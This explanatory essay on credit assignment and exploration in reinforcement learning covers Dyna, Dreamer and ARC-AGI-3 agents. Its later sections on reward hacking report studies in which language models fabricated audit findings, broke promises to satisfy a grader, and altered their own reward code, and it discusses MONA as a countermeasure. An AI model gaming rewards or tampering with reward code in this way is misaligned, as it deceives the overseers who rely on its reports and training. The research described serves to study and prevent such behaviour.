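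A simple Q-learner would not improve so quickly. After one rewarded run, it would raise only its estimate for the last junction, and its estimate for the first would stay at zero until the fourteenth rewarded run. A policy gradient learner would credit every turn of the rewarded run at once, including the wrong ones. The sudden improvement is therefore good evidence that the rats had learned the layout before there was food in the maze. It is weaker evidence that they learned without any reward, since leaving the maze may itself have been mildly rewarding. That would also explain why the rats without food improved slightly.

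### Planning with a learned model

Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, adds a world model to a learner such as Q-learning. After each real step, the learner updates its value estimates and records the reward and the next state in the model. It then picks some states and actions it has tried before, looks up what the model predicts, and updates its estimates as if those steps had just happened again.

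In the example with a ten-step corridor between the lever and the chest, the Q-learner needed 23 successful episodes to raise its estimate for the lever to 0.5. A Dyna learner could reach the same estimate after one successful episode by replaying it 22 times in its model, which takes 264 simulated steps. Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook describes a small maze in which a learner without planning took about 25 episodes to find a good route. A learner that made 50 simulated updates after every real step took about three.

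The Dreamer programs of Danijar Hafner and colleagues replace the table with neural networks. These compress each image into a short list of numbers and predict how those numbers and the reward will change after an action. The policy then trains on sequences predicted by these networks. In 2023, DreamerV3 became the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings or a curriculum. It trained on up to 100 million steps of play, about 58 days at normal speed, and received rewards for the items needed along the way.

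DreamerV3 imagined sequences only 15 steps long, which is less than a second of play, and relied on a critic to estimate the rewards after that. It therefore connected early steps with later ones in large part through the milestones and the critic, not by planning backwards from the diamond to the first piece of wood.

Dreamer 4 (2025) learned its world model from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and trained its policy entirely inside that model. It collected a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long episodes, although doing so takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The people in the recordings had already carried out the prerequisites, so the program did not have to discover them by playing.

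### Reasoning within one attempt

A language-model agent can make similar inferences during a single attempt, without any training between steps. What it has read and observed stays in its context, the text it works from. It might try the chest, find it shut, guess that the lever releases it, pull the lever and check whether the latch has moved. If it hasn't, the agent can drop that guess and test another.

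Reasoning can save many tests. Suppose one of thirty switches unlocks the chest when it is on. Testing the switches one at a time takes about 15 tries on average. An agent that suspects the other switches are harmless can turn on all thirty and try the chest once. But if the chest opens only for one arrangement of all thirty, reasoning doesn't help unless something in the room gives a clue.

Researchers have built many tests in which an agent has to discover the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026), itself a test of discovery in games, lists others that use puzzle and dungeon games, school science experiments and simulated biological systems. The best known is ARC-AGI-3, in which the agent has to discover the goal as well as the rules.

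### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games, 110 of them private. At each turn, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the controls do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules that the player had to discover earlier. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one public game in which small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it.

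The games contain no words, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go", so a lever would be an unlabelled shape. The designers also aimed to exclude levels that random play solves more than once in 10,000 attempts, which is the success rate for the lever when p = q = 0.01. The first level of a game can be easier, and in one game random play wins it once in 355 attempts.

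The score for a completed level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the human baseline for the number of actions and a is the number the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and a game's total cannot exceed 100%. Thinking and writing notes do not count as actions, so the score measures how much an agent has to try in the game, not how much computation it uses.

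The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished every level, so a typical person may not solve them all. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out anyone who got stuck earlier.

The best language model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. By November, several models were close to 100%. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with the newer models' scores on ARC Prize's standard set-up, reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

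| Model | Standard set-up | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |

The main difference for the GPT and Gemini models is what they can remember. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, so it has to retest guesses it has ruled out if it didn't record them. With a provider's own adapter, GPT-6 Astra could also keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and the software condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed all six levels of a game where no leading model had got past the first in the official set-up.

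The launch-day analysis in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that GPT-6 Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. These figures may have changed slightly, because ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch (Constantin 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). The organisers had expected AI to need many more actions than people even in games it could finish, but they found that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands the rules.

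### How the agents find the rules

GPT-6 Astra's notes recorded the objects, their positions, the rules it had worked out and its unfinished plans. When ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote programs to simulate the games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route planner, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. This is planning with a learned model, as in Dyna, except that the agent writes the model as explicit rules and can test a rule it has only guessed.

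Software around the model can require it to work this way. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had agents write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything observed so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with this method and 13% without it. The public games are easier than the private ones. The researchers also reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because the model scored only 13% without the method even at that setting.

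Smaller systems can also do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that ran for nine hours on one graphics processor without internet access and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tests guesses about the rules with short batches of actions and saves the confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. It has no learned exploration policy and does not train on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design choices.

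By contrast, the winner of a 2025 preview competition trained a network to predict which actions would change the screen and tried as many of them as it could. This approach resembles a search for novelty and scored 12.58%. The preview used different games, and the later systems had much stronger language models, so the difference between the two scores does not measure how much hypothesis testing adds.

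### What a model cannot tell about an untried lever

Planning can use only what the world model contains. If the learner has never pulled the lever, the first row of its table is missing. A planner that assumes untried actions do nothing will not pull the lever. More planning will not help, because every simulated episode uses the same incomplete table.

The learner must therefore still explore to collect data for its model. Suppose it already knows that the chest opens when the latch is up and that an open chest is worth 1. It then needs to see the lever raise the latch only once. With p = 0.01, this takes 100 episodes on average, compared with 10,000 without a model. Planning cannot reduce the 100 episodes unless the learner has some other reason to try the lever.

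A learner sometimes needs to retry actions it has tried before, because the world may have changed. In another maze from Sutton and Barto's textbook, a shorter route opened after the learner had found a good one. The standard Dyna learner never found the shortcut, because its model still had a wall there and planning with that model kept leading it back to the old route. A version with a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time, a simple form of uncertainty bonus, did find it.

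A neural network can predict the result of an action that wasn't in its training data, but it bases the prediction on similar actions. If nothing else on the wall has moved the latch, the network may predict that the lever won't either. This can be worse than a missing row in a table, because the learner may have no signal that the prediction is a guess.

Tolman and Honzik's rats did not face this difficulty, because they had walked to the end of the maze every day before the food appeared and had already made every turn they needed. Latent learning shows that an animal can connect steps to a reward very quickly once it has the data, but it does not explain how a learner first comes to try a step.

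### How far general knowledge fills the gap

Pre-training on large amounts of text, including descriptions of many levers, can let a language model predict that this lever might release something, even if nobody has ever pulled it. Like an action prior, this prediction makes the pull more likely. The model can also use it to work out what to check afterwards, such as whether a latch has moved.

The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that current models can do more than recall what levers are for, because the games leave out most familiar objects and symbols. Earlier models seem to have struggled more with working out what to do in an unfamiliar game than with carrying out a plan. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with software researchers had designed after studying a few other games. In a different game, it scored 0% with or without the software. The ARC Prize Foundation concludes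 that the right strategy could let the model solve some games, but strategies built for known games did not carry over reliably to new ones.

The newer models may have learned such strategies from similar games during training. The foundation's paper warns that developers can generate many lookalike tasks and train on them. It also reports that an earlier Gemini model used a previous ARC test's colour numbering, which the prompt had not mentioned. Private games prevent a model from memorising solutions, but high scores on them do not show how much of the skill comes from general knowledge and how much from practice on similar puzzles.

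The choice of games also limits how far the results apply to hidden prerequisites in general. A game was included only if at least two of ten people finished it within half an hour, so people can find every prerequisite in the test from a modest amount of evidence. The games involve no chance, and a player who makes a mistake can restart the level. In other tasks, the necessary step may be as arbitrary as a password, leave no visible trace or be impractical to test. General knowledge can even make the search longer. If a lever opens a locked chest, an agent that expects to need a key may spend a long time looking for one before it tries the lever.

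If an agent can work out the step, however, its reasoning can produce the successes that reinforcement learning needs. The agent's weights do not change during an attempt, so without saved notes it has to find the lever again on the next attempt. But if it works out the lever and opens the chest in 30% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures 94% of the time, so group-relative training can teach it to pull the lever more reliably.

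## When the undiscovered step is one the designers do not want

Some hidden prerequisites lead to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours, and at first scored each investigation on its own. The model learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Comparing investigations in pairs worked better, but keeping false alarms rare also required including models with nothing to find.

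Other hacks need preparation. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) defines a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy with a high return that requires at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone. The early step is a hidden prerequisite, like the lever, so it can be equally hard to discover. Suppose a hack takes five steps and the learner takes each with probability 0.01. The learner completes all five about once in ten billion attempts, so the chance that the hack occurs at all in ten million training attempts is only 0.1%.

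Rewards for honest work can also keep the learner away from a hack. In the room with the dish, suppose the 0.3 prize is the average reward for the job the designers want done, and the lever and chest are the hack. As before, pulling the lever has a negative advantage until the learner opens the chest more than 30% of the time after a pull. If the learner gets better at the intended job and its average reward rises to 0.9, that threshold rises to 90%. But if the job is so hard that honest attempts earn almost no reward, pulling the lever has a positive advantage from the start.

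Designers cannot rely on a harmful step being hard to find, because the methods that help a learner find useful steps can also help it find harmful ones. A novelty bonus, for example, rewards the learner for reaching any new state, including states the designers want it to avoid.

### Turner's argument about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that in model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, only the rewards a learner has received shape its policy. The reward for an undiscovered hack, however large, does not enter any update, just as the coin does not before the first success.

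In Turner's example, a person trains an AI to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button each time it does so. The updates strengthen whatever led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The AI may later learn that the button produces the reward, but this gives it no motive to press the button, because no update has reinforced seeking button presses. It might even avoid the button if it cares about putting rubbish away and foresees that pressing the button would train it to care about something else.

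Convergence theorems seem to contradict this, since they guarantee that some algorithms find the policy with the highest reward, which could include pressing the button. Turner replies that the theorems require the learner to try every action, and that a learner that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself. Another argument is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce an AI that wants reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object, for example, training favours reaching red objects as much as earning reward.

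An AI that presses the button by accident early in training would become more likely to press it again. Turner recommends keeping the button out of the AI's reach until the AI can predict the effects of pressing it.

Reward hacking could still be common even if this argument is correct. The argument concerns what Turner calls a reward optimizer, an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. A model can learn a hack simply because the hack earned a reward in earlier attempts, even if the model does not pursue reward for its own sake.

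### Foreseeing a hack

A capable model may be able to foresee a hack without first stumbling on it. An agent that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game might also work out that some action would raise its score without doing the intended task. Language models also start reinforcement learning with some knowledge of graders and rewards from their training text, so they may already reason about reward, and the updates can reinforce that reasoning. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that the essay had not analysed this case.

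Even with foresight, the model has to carry out the hack and receive the reward before training can reinforce it, because the update rule is the same. But foresight can make the first attempt far more likely. If a model plans and completes the five-step hack in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts will include the hack about 8% of the time.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models act on beliefs about what a grader rewards. They used checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders prefer honesty. These preferences are reversed in the second copy's documents. Both copies then had to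 choose between keeping a promise and breaking it to finish a coding task. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's choice depended heavily on a belief that came from documents, not from rewards. But it had already broken the promise about as often before the fine-tuning, so the larger effect came from the documents about honesty, which suppressed this existing habit. The experiment is good evidence that a model can act on its belief about what the grader rewards, but it does not show that a model can plan a new hack with several steps.

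Across 14 coding tests, o3's tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The growth in o3 may therefore depend on the model or on how its developers trained it.

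### Easy hacks as a curriculum

Easier forms of gaming can act as a curriculum for worse ones. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks whose rewards it could game. The first rewarded telling users what they wanted to hear, and later ones rewarded more serious dishonesty. The researchers then tested the model on a new task where it could alter the code that calculated its reward.

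The model tried to do so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. A model that had not trained on the series never tried in 100,000 trials, which puts its true rate below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Training on the series therefore seems to have made the behaviour at least 40 times as likely. At 0.14%, about 11 in every 1,000 groups of eight attempts would contain it, which is often enough for further training to reinforce it.

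The model had never received a reward for altering the code, so what it learned from the easier tasks must have carried over. This shows that rewards can affect more than the actions that earned them. But the low rate also fits Turner's view, because a model that mainly pursued reward would have altered the code much more often if it recognized that it could. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

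In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the company's production training environments. They first gave models knowledge of possible hacks, which made the hacks much easier to discover. Højmark and colleagues cite the study as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, and that changing the training prompts to reduce the conflict between intended and rewarded behaviour can partly prevent this. Because the models started with knowledge of hacks, the study is better evidence of what can happen after a model learns to hack than of how often it would find hacks unaided.

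### Varied training favours general strategies

The variety of training tasks affects which strategies spread. Suppose a model makes 100,000 training attempts, divided equally among its environments. In each attempt, it has a 1% chance of using a local trick, which works only in that environment, and a 1% chance of using a general strategy, which works in all of them. With 10 environments, it tries each local trick about 100 times. With 10,000 environments, it makes ten attempts in each, and in about 90% of the environments it never tries the local trick. In both cases, it uses the general strategy about 1,000 times, and every success can make that strategy more likely in all environments.

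*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a mathematical framework for such effects. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Turner's essay had raised a similar possibility, that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward while reinforcing habits specific to each task only narrowly.

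An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows when this strategy could win. Each attempt uses either reasoning about reward or a local skill specific to the environment, and both improve with practice. In a single environment, reasoning about reward wins if it starts with an advantage that the local skill does not erase quickly, or if it improves much faster. With more environments, it can win from a lower starting probability if it helps on average and carries over between environments at least as well as the local skills.

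The toy model's author calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including the one that practising the local skill does not help attempts that use reasoning about reward. A commenter points out that arithmetic is useful across many tasks but is not a form of reward seeking. Varied training could therefore favour useful general skills as well as unwanted ones.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates that the strategies a model tries first can affect which one it ends up with. A model could therefore influence its own training through what it explores.

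### Removing the indirect reward

Designers can also stop the payoff of a hack from reinforcing the preparation for it. Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, is short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions with a high value of

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's judgement:

reward now + approval

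The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another model, but the forecast must not depend on the observed results of the action.

In the lever task, ordinary training credits a pull with the coin that may follow. MONA deliberately removes this indirect reward, so the coin counts only towards opening the chest, and the pull earns only the overseer's approval. Potential-based shaping could not prevent a hack this way, because it leaves the best policy unchanged even when that policy is a hack.

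Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy, and its programs did poorly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, it earned a lower training reward but wrote better programs. Models tried writing easy tests under both methods, but MONA did not reinforce this because it changed which actions received credit.

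In the second task, a model summarised loan applications and then made decisions from the summaries. The designers wanted it to ignore nationality, but they had built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision. After ordinary training, changing only the applicant's nationality greatly reduced the model's score, so its decisions must have depended on nationality. After training with MONA, the change had no effect.

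The third task was a small grid world in which the learner could interfere with a sensor and collect a reward twice. The researchers varied the learner's horizon, which is the number of steps of later reward it took into account. A longer horizon made the hack more likely. With accurate approval, a horizon of one step was enough to learn the intended behaviour. With very noisy approval, the learner needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but some horizons still gave good results without the hack.

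The hack returned in the loan task when the researchers based the approval on outcomes. They let a frozen model finish each episode and used the resulting score as the approval for the summary, so the later reward also reinforced the earlier step. Step rewards that a learner calculates from its own later attempts would also restore this indirect reward.

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within a single step, so designers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. It also removes only the reinforcement for preparing a hack, so a model that foresees a hack and has another reason to attempt it could still do so.

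### Useful preparation that MONA may lose

MONA also removes the indirect reward for useful preparation. Suppose the overseer sees no purpose in the lever and gives the same approval whether or not the learner pulls it. Starting from p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the learner still gets the coin occasionally, and each success makes it more likely to open the chest but no more likely to pull the lever. Even if it learns to open the chest every time, its average return stays near 0.1, while ordinary training could raise that return towards 1.

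Farquhar and colleagues give a real example from AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from DeepMind. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Human overseers would probably not have approved the move in advance, so MONA would have been unlikely to teach it.

The loss is smaller if the overseer can recognise a useful step without having thought of it first. The learner could explain why pulling the lever would help, although Farquhar and colleagues warn that such explanations can make single-step hacking more likely. Designers could also ask better forecasters, such as a research team or a prediction market. Another option is to pass rewards back over a few steps, which would teach the learner some useful preparations that soon lead to reward, but could also teach it hacks that take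 only a few steps.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for AI systems of the time, because they expected that designers could detect and correct most hacks. They consider it most valuable when the reward is imperfect and people cannot reliably judge the strategies a learner might find. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a surprising strategy that wins is good. With an imperfect reward, a surprising strategy that scores well could be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.
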